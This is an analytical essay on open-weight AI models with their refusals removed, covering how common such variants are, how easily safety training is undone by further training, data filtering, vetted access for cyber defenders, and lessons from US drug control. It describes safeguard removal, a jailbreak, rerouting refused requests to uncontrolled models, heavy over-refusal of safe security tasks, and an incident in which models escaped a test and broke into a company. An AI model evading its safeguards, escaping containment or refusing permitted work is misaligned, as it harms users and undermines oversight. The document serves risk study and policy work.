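The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that a release is irreversible because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely hindered its tests of unaltered versions of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading Chinese models. The paper describes refusal training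 as "often easily reversible" for someone who has the weights.

Most users of an altered model need no special skill, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to run (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Concordia AI, an AI-safety organization, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, produced the framework together. It also warns that refusals can disappear by accident, because further training on harmless data sometimes weakens them. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own paperwork could unintentionally create a low-refusal variant.

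### How many altered models are there, and who uses them?

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of criminal use. It counts "uncensored" models, which include both refusal-ablated models and models that never learned to refuse.

Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models, too many to test one by one. Lin and colleagues therefore collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and traced the models and training datasets each one came from. They trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and the same number of safety-trained ones, then used it to label the rest. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. As a check, the team gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 models from this group. Those models complied 69% of the time, compared with 23% for 22 safety-trained models.

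About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware, so there is less variety than the total makes it seem. The team traced 1,620 to further training and only 548 to direct removal of refusals. Download figures are a poor guide to demand for altered models, because the most downloaded entry, at almost 20 million, is an ordinary base model with no moderation to remove, made by the French company Mistral.

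*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted originals separately from copies, tracking 3,471 original repositories and 8,164 redistributions. Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to about 3,000, so the two studies roughly agree. By Lin and colleagues' count, new uploads rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also cites a 2025 analysis by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which found that the most active 5% of producers had made 60% of them.

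Lin and colleagues then looked for services built on these models and confirmed 52 websites. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling, with some offering more than one. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and had reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. On three underground forums, the team found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty advertised services, and in the others, experienced users taught newcomers to build their own.

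This is good evidence that criminals use such models, but weaker evidence of how much crime results. The researchers counted all sexual role-play as malicious, although much of it may be lawful fiction for adults. Their forum search could also miss sellers who don't name the model they use. Of 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, they judged only 14 to be designed for malicious services. Most of the others had harmless purposes, such as document processing or voice assistance.

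### Can a safeguard survive alteration?

Some researchers try to train refusals, or ignorance of a dangerous subject, so deeply into a model that later training cannot easily undo them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares developers' claims about these methods with the results of outside tests. Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. When other teams test these defenses, the best hold for only several hundred steps (small updates to the model's parameters). Ordinary safety training can fail within dozens of steps.

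The stronger defenses tend to make a model less fluent and less knowledgeable for every user. They would also hinder a security team that wanted to reduce refusals on its own copy for legitimate work. According to Tse and colleagues, "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, tends to hide the knowledge instead, and a little further training on unrelated material can bring it back.

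Even a large improvement in defenses might not delay an attacker for long. Casper and colleagues note that overcoming a defense that lasts thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They argue that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough training on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome.

Developers can at least test before release what an altered version of their model could do. OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful uses and reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

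### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it and cannot reveal it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents on dual-use biology.

The filter had two stages. A keyword search let through about 91% of documents and flagged the rest, which a small classifier could then check to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training collection.

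The team measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. It then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given the best safeguards added after initial training. Training on unrelated text quickly undid those added safeguards but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

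O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that someone able to run 100 could easily run more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The data used in their test is a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, yet it cost more than $200,000 to produce. The experiment also used small models that were not competitive with others of their size, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out a laboratory project.

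Filtering has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the questions came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. An additional safeguard lowered their performance, but none of the team's defenses withstood hostile training combined with supplied information.

### What filtering costs defenders

Filtering training data often removes knowledge that a biosecurity team needs, such as how a virus escapes the immune system. Changing the filtered model's refusals would not help a vaccine developer, because the model would still lack the knowledge to answer well.

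O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, including high-school and college biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of those comparisons because both overlapped too much with the filtered material, so the result doesn't show whether a virologist would find the model less useful. The strictest filter also discarded harmless documents that contained flagged words.

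Defenders can use the gap in the safeguard to get around this drawback. A laboratory can give its own papers to a filtered model and ask about them. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to a database of the withheld knowledge. The provider would then control a collection of documents instead of a second, less restricted model. No one has shown that either arrangement works as well as a model that learned the subject in training. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models.

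Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity because dangerous biological knowledge is precise and comes from a fairly small set of documents, while hacking skill builds on general programming. A model learns to recognize and repair flaws from the same code, bug reports and patches, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers could ruin the model for defenders. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for abilities this closely intertwined.

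Filtering training data does even less to prevent hate speech or harassment, which require no rare knowledge. Removing toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse, and in some tests it made them easier to misuse. Filtering can also fail in biology. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal.

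### Controlling dangerous biological data

If attackers need scarce data to undo filtering through further training, restricting that data would make filtering last longer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model how to make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity.

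The evidence on excluding training data comes from specialized biological models. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training. Evo 2, which works with genomes, did poorly on human viruses after a similar exclusion, but improved when researchers trained it further on the missing sequences. Exclusion therefore limits a model only while outsiders lack the data, and much viral sequence data is already public.

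For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to work inside secure computing environments. Approved researchers would run their code there and could take out only results that had passed a check. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay there. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, but not for very large AI training runs.

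Legitimate scientists would face credential checks, monitoring and less freedom to share their work. Bloomfield and colleagues would limit this harm by lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They describe their levels as hypotheses that need testing. If models can learn the dangerous properties from ordinary sequences alone, restricting the more detailed data will achieve much less.

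### Licenses, hosting platforms and staged release

Many developers publish their weights under a license that forbids harmful uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains why these terms are hard to enforce. They rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. A developer may also be unable to sue someone who got the model from another user. Companies will probably comply anyway, because breaking the terms exposes them to legal risk. A license can therefore stop a security firm from using a model but have little effect on a criminal.

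License breaches are common even when the terms have nothing to do with harm. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 websites charged for or otherwise commercially used models whose licenses did not allow it. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions also tend to get lost when someone alters a model and uploads it again.

A license can still give a hosting platform grounds to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face cited the license of the underlying project when it removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping. Removal makes a model harder for casual users to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a significant barrier, but determined users can get copies elsewhere.

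Platforms have used this power sparingly. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts against uncensored models only when users report them. It had labeled 16.5% of the models in the study as not for all audiences. A third had already spread to five other platforms.

Stricter rules on one site may just push developers of harmful models to others. *Monet* (2026) counted 23,947 image models tailored for harmful services across eight platforms. Developers began moving to other sites around April 2025, when Civitai, a large host of image models, tightened its content rules. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the move was connected to the new rules.

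A small group makes most uncensored language models, so a platform could cover many of them by reviewing its most active uploaders. Removing all uncensored models would also hurt defenders. Lin and colleagues found 413 whose makers described them as suited to offensive security, which includes authorized testing, and 390 described as suited to medical advice or anatomy.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI gave its newer model, GLM-5.3, to vetted security partners first, then opened hosted access, and released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives defenders a head start and lets the developer reconsider before releasing the weights. However, everyone else has to wait, and the protection ends once the weights are out.

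### How good are the models that people alter?

The original open model limits what an altered version can do. In AISI's tests from July 2026, the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer of these tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders fighting back.

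For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months. Open models may not always catch up on the same schedule. AISI measured unusually large jumps in hacking ability from two closed models in April 2026, and could not say when open ones would match them. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that another Chinese model, then about to become open-weight, was significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

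It is less clear how much quality a model loses when someone removes its refusals. Lin and colleagues measured how often altered models complied, and had two other AI models rate how harmful the answers were. They did not compare the models' ordinary work before and after the change. A high harmfulness rating does not show that malicious code runs, or that an analysis of such code is correct. A defender considering an altered model should therefore compare it with the original on tasks that the original does not refuse.

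## Is controlling access worthwhile if open models can be altered?

Controlling access is worthwhile as long as a closed model would help attackers much more than the open models they can already download and alter. The risk a model adds beyond existing tools is called its marginal risk. Defenders can download open models too, so special access benefits them only to the extent that the closed model is more useful. As open models catch up, vetting prevents less harm, and special access helps defenders less.

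### The case for opening closed models to everyone

Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions hold back defenders more than attackers. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can make them more useful than closed models by removing their safety training and training them on attack techniques. Attackers also have good reason to avoid closed models, because a provider's security team may notice them and cut them off. Saxe therefore wants providers to offer their strongest cyber capabilities widely, and to rely on monitoring and responding quickly to abuse.

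Saxe also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do. There are far more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization by traditional means, so AI adds less to what they can do. Criminals have had AI that helps them trick people for years, and it has not transformed their operations.

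That last point is weak evidence about newer AI agents, which can carry out much of an intrusion themselves. Saxe wrote on July 1, 2026, and later that month OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. No criminal was directing them, so the incident is evidence of what models can do, not of how attackers are using them.

Cisco Talos reports that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after providers banned the groups, which gives some support to Saxe's claim about monitoring. But the groups had used closed models before the bans, and providers cannot take back an exploit that a model has already written. Wide access would also help unskilled attackers who could not set up a large open model themselves.

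Much AI-assisted crime would continue even if access to the best models were strictly controlled. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that mid-tier systems already give malicious groups a meaningful advantage.

### The defender's window

OpenAI agrees that open models are only months behind, but concludes that defenders should get the best models first. In *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman explains that the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines the window as a brief period in which AI gives defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, defenders have this advantage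 because they can give AI agents direct access to their own code and use closed models that are ahead of the open ones available to attackers.

A temporary head start can have lasting value, because flaws that defenders fix stay fixed when attackers get better models. A large company can also fix a lot in a few months. When OpenAI searched its own systems for flaws, it mobilized more than 250 people and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

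Few organizations can do that. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) accepts that restricting the model is a practical way to gain time, but objects that it favors companies with large compliance budgets. Those companies depend on open-source software whose independent maintainers have no such budgets and still have to deal with the flaws that automated tools find. OpenAI subsidizes maintainers, which partly addresses this objection, and says that more than 30 open-source projects, including cURL, Go and Python, have committed to join Patch the Planet. Those projects are a small share of the software that companies rely on, and a maintainer still has to review each fix.

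Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the window as a race. It succeeds only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find an equally good substitute and before the model's public release. If both waiting times are random and independent, with a constant chance of ending at any moment, the probability of success is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers take three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year. The chance of success is 11%, and an endless window would barely raise it. If defenders took three months on average and attackers took six months, the chance with a one-year window would be 67%. Helping defenders work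 faster can therefore matter more than restricting the model for longer.

Restricting access can backfire because it delays only people who cannot get a similar model elsewhere. An intelligence service may steal the model's weights or use a foreign equivalent while a small hospital waits for approval. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the resulting danger an "offensive overhang", in which organizations grow more vulnerable because attackers have capabilities that defenders lack. Restriction does delay unskilled attackers, however, because they also cannot get a similar model elsewhere.

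Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Openly released weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, lasting controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares count combinations of assumptions and are not the probabilities that each policy is right. The share for controlled access varied from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions. Controlled access did best where unskilled misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

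### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows how the size of the gap between closed and open models affects a decision about one group of applicants. A provider should approve the group if:

number of defenders × benefit to each > expected harm from diverted accounts + cost of checking

A diverted account is an approved account that ends up serving an attacker because someone stole it or its owner lent or misused it. Benefit and harm count only to the extent that they exceed what would result if the same people used the best open substitute.

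In this invented example, 1,000 defenders apply for a year's access, and checking them costs $3,000 each, or $3 million in total. Despite the checks, four approved accounts are diverted to attackers. If the provider opened the model to everyone instead, attackers would use 12 accounts. If the gap between this model and altered open models is large, each defender gains $20,000 and each attacker does $2.5 million in extra harm. If the gap is small, both figures are a tenth as large.

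| | Benefit to defenders | Harm with checks | Net value with checks | Net value if open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | $20 million | $10 million | +$7 million | −$10 million |
| Small gap | $2 million | $1 million | −$2 million | −$1 million |
| Small gap for attackers, large gap for defenders | $20 million | $1 million | +$16 million | +$17 million |

A net value of zero means nobody gets the closed model without its usual refusals, so defenders and attackers both use the open substitute.

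The checks prevent $20 million of harm when the gap is large, and approving the group is the best choice. When the gap is small, they prevent only $2 million of harm but cost $3 million. Dropping the checks would not make the program worthwhile, because special access would be worth only $2 million to the defenders and attackers would do $3 million of harm, so the defenders might as well use the open model. With these numbers, vetted access is no longer worth its cost once the gap falls below 30% of its original size.

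Cheaper checks would extend the program's useful life. At $500 per applicant, vetted access would still come out $500,000 ahead with the small gap, as long as the lighter checks let through no more attackers. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment for open-weight releases, with the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the closed frontier and simpler measures for those well below it. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that when open models already match a developer's model, the developer may do better to promote it to defenders than to restrict it.

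The last row of the table best fits Saxe's argument. In it, attackers use altered open models freely, but many defenders can't, perhaps because a bank forbids Chinese models or a charity lacks the hardware. Opening the closed model to everyone then does slightly better than vetting, but 17 malicious accounts instead of 12 would reverse that result. However, the example ignores defenders who would use an open service but never apply to a vetted one, and counting them would strengthen Saxe's argument.

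Estimates of average harm can also miss a small chance of disaster. If each diverted account added a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from each would rise by $100 million, far more than the whole group's benefit. This matters most in biology, where a provider should be slow to assume that the gap is small.

In cybersecurity, the gap between open-weight and leading models depends on the task. AISI puts it at four to seven months overall, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a much larger gap on difficult exploits. The test used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model on the test, failed the hardest levels. An exploit developer may therefore be in the first row of the table while a colleague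 who analyzes logs is in the second.

A fair comparison also includes the software around the model, known as the harness. SANS argues that a well-built harness already let older models do serious vulnerability research. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that used an open-weight model to find ten unknown flaws in a web browser. It ran on 192 graphics processors for a week, which a government could afford more easily than a petty criminal. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient. A provider that compares models without a harness will overestimate how much its access controls hold back a well-funded attacker. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools.

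### Defenders who run their own models

Some defenders avoid access controls by running an open model themselves. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, calls the burden that refusals place on defenders the "safety penalty". Each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work, while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse. Talos wants security teams to have "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do. The teams would still have safeguards, but they would set their own.

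Restrictions on closed models can greatly hinder people who work on vulnerabilities. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks based on known flaws. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Still, in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the best closed models were much better at investigating logs than the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash, so Talos goes too far when it suggests that defenders now get little extra capability by accepting these restrictions.

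Talos describes four ways for a team to get a model under its own control:

- **Its own hardware.** The team chooses the model and sets all the rules, but graphics processors are expensive and can take months to arrive, and few security teams have the expertise.
- **Rented infrastructure.** A cloud company runs the team's chosen model without adding refusals. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may bring the provider's filters back.
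- **A fallback.** The team uses a closed model for most work, and a gateway automatically sends refused requests to a smaller model that the team controls.
- **A shared model.** Companies in one industry pay for a model together. They have to agree on its rules, and a large attack could make all of them need it at once.

The fallback suits most teams best because they can still use the stronger model for tasks it doesn't refuse. But some refusals are correct. If an attacker has tampered with an AI agent's instructions, automatic rerouting could send a harmful command to a model that will carry it out. Teams should log rerouted requests and require a person to approve any that would change a live system.

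Security companies are already building products this way. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes an alliance of 15 vendors, founded in July, whose proposed design lets customers switch models when the first declines a task. The article says Claude Opus and Fable mostly refused to help Hugging Face. Vendors have a commercial interest in this account, but there are other reasons to use several models. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

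Confidentiality is a strong reason to run a model in-house, because hosted programs often keep records and some clients forbid sharing their data. Another reason is that access to a hosted model can be cut off. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Access returned about three weeks later. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic believed the trigger was a jailbreak that essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This was an argument about marginal risk, and there was no agreed way to settle it. Even customers who had carefully followed the rules could not prevent the shutdown, whereas a team with its own model could have kept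 working.

Running a model brings new risks, too. The team becomes responsible for updating the model, isolating it from other systems, and checking where it came from, notes theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm. Saxe worries about Chinese-controlled models executing commands on servers throughout democratic countries. A team can reduce that danger by keeping the model in a sealed environment and giving it read-only copies of the evidence.

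The biggest drawback of an open model is that no provider can see misuse or cut off access. However, denying defenders a model that anyone can download would not keep it from attackers. The danger comes mostly from the team's own staff and from mistakes by its AI agents, so the organization should restrict who can use the model and keep logs that someone outside the team reviews. It should also try an unaltered model first, because an altered copy may come from a stranger and perform worse. GLM-5.2 did Hugging Face's work without having its refusals removed.

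theCUBE Research recommends running open models for work where a refusal in a crisis or a leak of data would be unacceptable, and keeping hosted models for other tasks. That division makes sense if the team has tested the open model on the work in advance. A team that first tries its fallback during an attack may find that the model cannot do the job.

### When should a provider hand over the weights?

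Giving a defender the weights of a closed model is a much bigger step than letting that defender run a public one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that for some high-risk models with clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers should be able to download the weights. Its examples are dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share sensitive genetic and health data with approved researchers. Experience with such data would count in an applicant's favor, but a leaked model could still give many attackers a new ability.

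In the worked example, if a leaked copy reached 200 attackers and each did $2.5 million in extra harm, the total would be $500 million. Even a 1% chance of a leak would then have an expected cost of $5 million per recipient, while a team of 50 analysts would gain only $1 million. If the gap between the restricted model and open models is small, the expected cost falls to $500,000 and the team's benefit to $100,000. An open model, which the team could also run privately, would then do nearly as well.

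Giving a defender a model's weights is therefore hard to justify unless a leak would do little harm. The model might be useful mainly for defense, such as one that only sorts malware into families. Or the developer might be about to publish the weights, so a leak would give attackers the model only a few weeks early. In either case, the defender should show that open models are inadequate and that hosted access cannot work, for example because the evidence is on a network with no outside connection.

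If confidentiality is the only obstacle, the provider could first offer to run the model in an isolated cloud environment where the customer controls the data and the provider controls the weights. This would let the provider withdraw access later. After handing over the weights, the provider can require the customer by contract to keep logs, use approved machines and delete the model when the work ends, but it cannot be sure that no copy remains.

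## What can the rules for controlled drugs teach?

US drug law is a partly useful guide for controlling low-refusal variants. Registration and the duty to report suspicious orders carry over to hosted models. Quotas and stock counts do not protect downloadable weights, because someone can copy a file without removing the original. The opioid crisis also shows that a duty to report achieves little when companies profit from not reporting and the government loses the reports it receives.

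Like these models, opioid painkillers have legitimate users, in their case hospitals and patients, but do great harm in the wrong hands. No author appears to have worked out this comparison for AI. Feldman and colleagues' plan for vetting biologists comes closest, but it draws on banks' rules against money laundering rather than on drug law.

### How the Controlled Substances Act works

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers only drugs that Congress or federal agencies have chosen to control, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) explains. Which of five schedules a drug belongs in depends mainly on how likely people are to abuse it and whether it has an accepted medical use in the US.

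| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes | Oxycodone, fentanyl |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Ketamine |
| IV | Lower than III | Yes | Tramadol, diazepam |
| V | Lowest | Yes | Some cough syrups with codeine |

Schedule I leaves out some very dangerous drugs because they have medical uses. Fentanyl can kill in tiny doses, but it is in Schedule II because doctors use it for severe pain. Most of its chemical relatives are in Schedule I. The law defines them by their structure, so it covers even compounds that nobody has made yet. This stops chemists from escaping control by slightly changing a molecule, but it may also restrict some compounds that are harmless or useful.

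Apart from a few exempt groups, companies, pharmacies and doctors that handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). They may pass the drugs only to one another or to patients. Congress designed this as a "closed system of distribution", and any transaction outside it counts as diversion. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) describes many of the controls in this system.

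Each year, the DEA decides how much oxycodone American manufacturers may produce in total. It gives each manufacturer a share and sets separate quotas for the companies that turn the bulk drug into tablets. A pharmacy buys the tablets from a distributor with an official order form, which the law requires for most transfers of Schedule I and II drugs. Both keep records and count their stock at least every two years. If a pharmacy received 10,000 tablets, dispensed 8,000 and has 1,500 left, it has to explain what happened to the other 500. It must report a theft or significant loss to the DEA within one business day of discovering it.

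Manufacturers and distributors also have to watch their customers. They must tell the DEA about any suspicious order, which the rules define as one that is of unusual size or frequency or departs substantially from the normal pattern. They must not fill an order they have found suspicious. They also routinely report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to the DEA, which keeps the data in a database called ARCOS.

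To revoke a registration, the DEA normally issues an "order to show cause", and the holder can keep doing business until the case ends. In cases of imminent danger, the DEA can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops the holder at once.

### Registering to study a Schedule I drug

Suppose a university pharmacologist wants to test whether the standard overdose treatment works against a new relative of fentanyl. The substance is in Schedule I, so the pharmacologist needs a special research registration, even if they are also a doctor who can prescribe Schedule II drugs.

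Under the ordinary process, the pharmacologist sends the DEA an application and a study protocol. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) judges the pharmacologist's qualifications and the study's merits. The pharmacologist also needs permission under state law, and a DEA investigator normally visits to check how the laboratory will store the drug and keep records. After approval, the pharmacologist can order the drug, and the DEA can return to inspect the laboratory.

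Congress shortened this process in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). If HHS funds the study, the pharmacologist can now send a notice with the substance's name, the quantity, the grant number and proof of state authorization. The DEA then has 45 days to approve the registration or begin proceedings to deny it. A researcher who already holds a Schedule I or II research registration can start work 30 days after sending the notice. Researchers can use either route only if HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs runs or funds the study, or if the drug has an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration for investigational use; otherwise, they still apply in the ordinary way.

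The faster routes keep some controls. The pharmacologist may possess only the quantity stated in the notice and must send another to get more. Colleagues can work under the pharmacologist's registration unless the DEA objects within 30 days, but the DEA can treat anything they do with the drug as the pharmacologist's own act. The DEA no longer has to do a new inspection when the pharmacologist adds a drug from the same schedule or a less strict one, but it still can if it sees a need.

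Researchers have had trouble using these reforms. The Act gave the Attorney General until January 16, 2026 to issue rules for carrying it out. In February, BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026) warned researchers that the DEA had not yet addressed many questions. In July, the advocacy group Students for Sensible Drug Policy reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) that no rules had appeared. The Act applies even without them, so researchers have a right to the faster process but little official guidance on how to use it.

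The evidence that Schedule I rules delayed research is weaker than the evidence on opioid diversion. Congress removed repeat inspections and separate registrations for colleagues, evidently because it considered the old process too slow. Lawrence and Pozen (2026) argue in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* that the Controlled Substances Act has "inhibited needed access" to drugs while enabling an opioid crisis. But neither the reforms nor these criticisms show how many studies the rules delayed, or for how long.

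A drug stays in Schedule I partly because it has no accepted medical use, but the Schedule I rules make it harder to run the studies that could establish one. A provider could create a similar problem by withholding a low-refusal variant until somebody proved that it helped defenders, because defenders cannot prove that without access.

### How the system performed in the opioid crisis

The controls did not stop the DEA from approving a large increase in supply. Its national quota for oxycodone rose from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 kilograms in 2013, about four and a half times as much. Opioid overdose deaths rose throughout that period, but the agency did not cut the quota substantially until 2017. Responding to the inspector general, the distributors' trade association stressed that the DEA itself had raised the quotas (*HDA's statement on Inspector General's DEA report*, Chain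 Drug Review).

A quota limits the total supply but does not show who gets it. If the regulator estimates need from past sales, diverted pills can look like medical demand and justify a higher quota. The DEA could consider any relevant factor when setting quotas, but its rules did not explicitly list diversion as one until 2018.

Sales data showed where painkillers went. Local governments say that pharmacies in Cabell County, West Virginia, received more than 127 million of the pills between 2006 and 2014 (Bloomberg Law, *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling*, 2025). The county has fewer than 100,000 residents, so they received more than 140 pills per resident per year. Documents and data unsealed by a court in 2019 showed that the DEA had massive amounts of information about the oversupply while overdoses were rising (Medical Xpress, 2019).

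The DEA used this information slowly. Some companies reported to ARCOS monthly and others quarterly, so investigators had to wait for a full year's data before they could analyze it properly. A problem that emerged in early 2018 might go unnoticed until 2019. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which medical examiners had found in hundreds of people who died of overdoses in Florida.

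The DEA also registered applicants it had barely checked. With 1.7 million registrants, it relied on most doctors and pharmacists to disclose their own past misconduct. Someone who lost a registration could apply again the next day. The Justice Department's inspector general describes a dentist with a 25-year history of substance abuse who surrendered his registration twice and got it back.

Enforcement also weakened. The DEA issued 59 immediate suspension orders in fiscal year 2011 but five in 2015. Part of the drop came from the end of two large operations in Florida, but a judge had also criticized the agency's evidence, and its investigators and lawyers worked badly together. In ordinary cases, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to make a final decision after receiving a judge's recommendation, and the doctor or company could keep handling drugs in the meantime.

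Tighter control of pills would not have prevented every death, because many later deaths involved heroin or illegally made fentanyl. The inspector general quotes a presidential commission that mentions the hypothesis that scarcer, more expensive prescription opioids helped push people towards those drugs. Restrictions on closed AI models could similarly push some users towards altered open models that nobody monitors. But a criminal who switches models endangers others, whereas people who switched to street drugs mainly endangered themselves.

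### Why reports of suspicious orders failed

Most reports never reached anyone who could compare them. In 2008, the DEA created a central database for suspicious orders, but the rules required companies to report to its local offices, and the agency had no procedure for passing those reports on. By August 2017, the database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Those eight had broken DEA rules and had agreed to report to headquarters as part of a settlement. When the inspector general asked local offices for the other companies' reports, staff could not find them.

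The reports were also hard to use. Companies did not have to explain why an order was suspicious, and each could set its own standard for what was unusual. Analysis Group's *Making the Right Call* says that in nearly 50 years the DEA had offered little guidance beyond the wording of the rule. Congress wrote a definition of suspicious orders into law in 2018.

Many suspicious orders were never reported. A distributor typically sets a monthly limit for each pharmacy and reviews orders that exceed it. If it raises the limit whenever a pharmacy wants more, even a very large order will look normal. In October 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit revived a lawsuit against the three largest distributors, AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson (*City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, 2025). According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly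 (2025), the court told the trial judge to consider the companies' pattern of raising these limits and how it affected their duty to report. The court has not decided whether the companies must pay.

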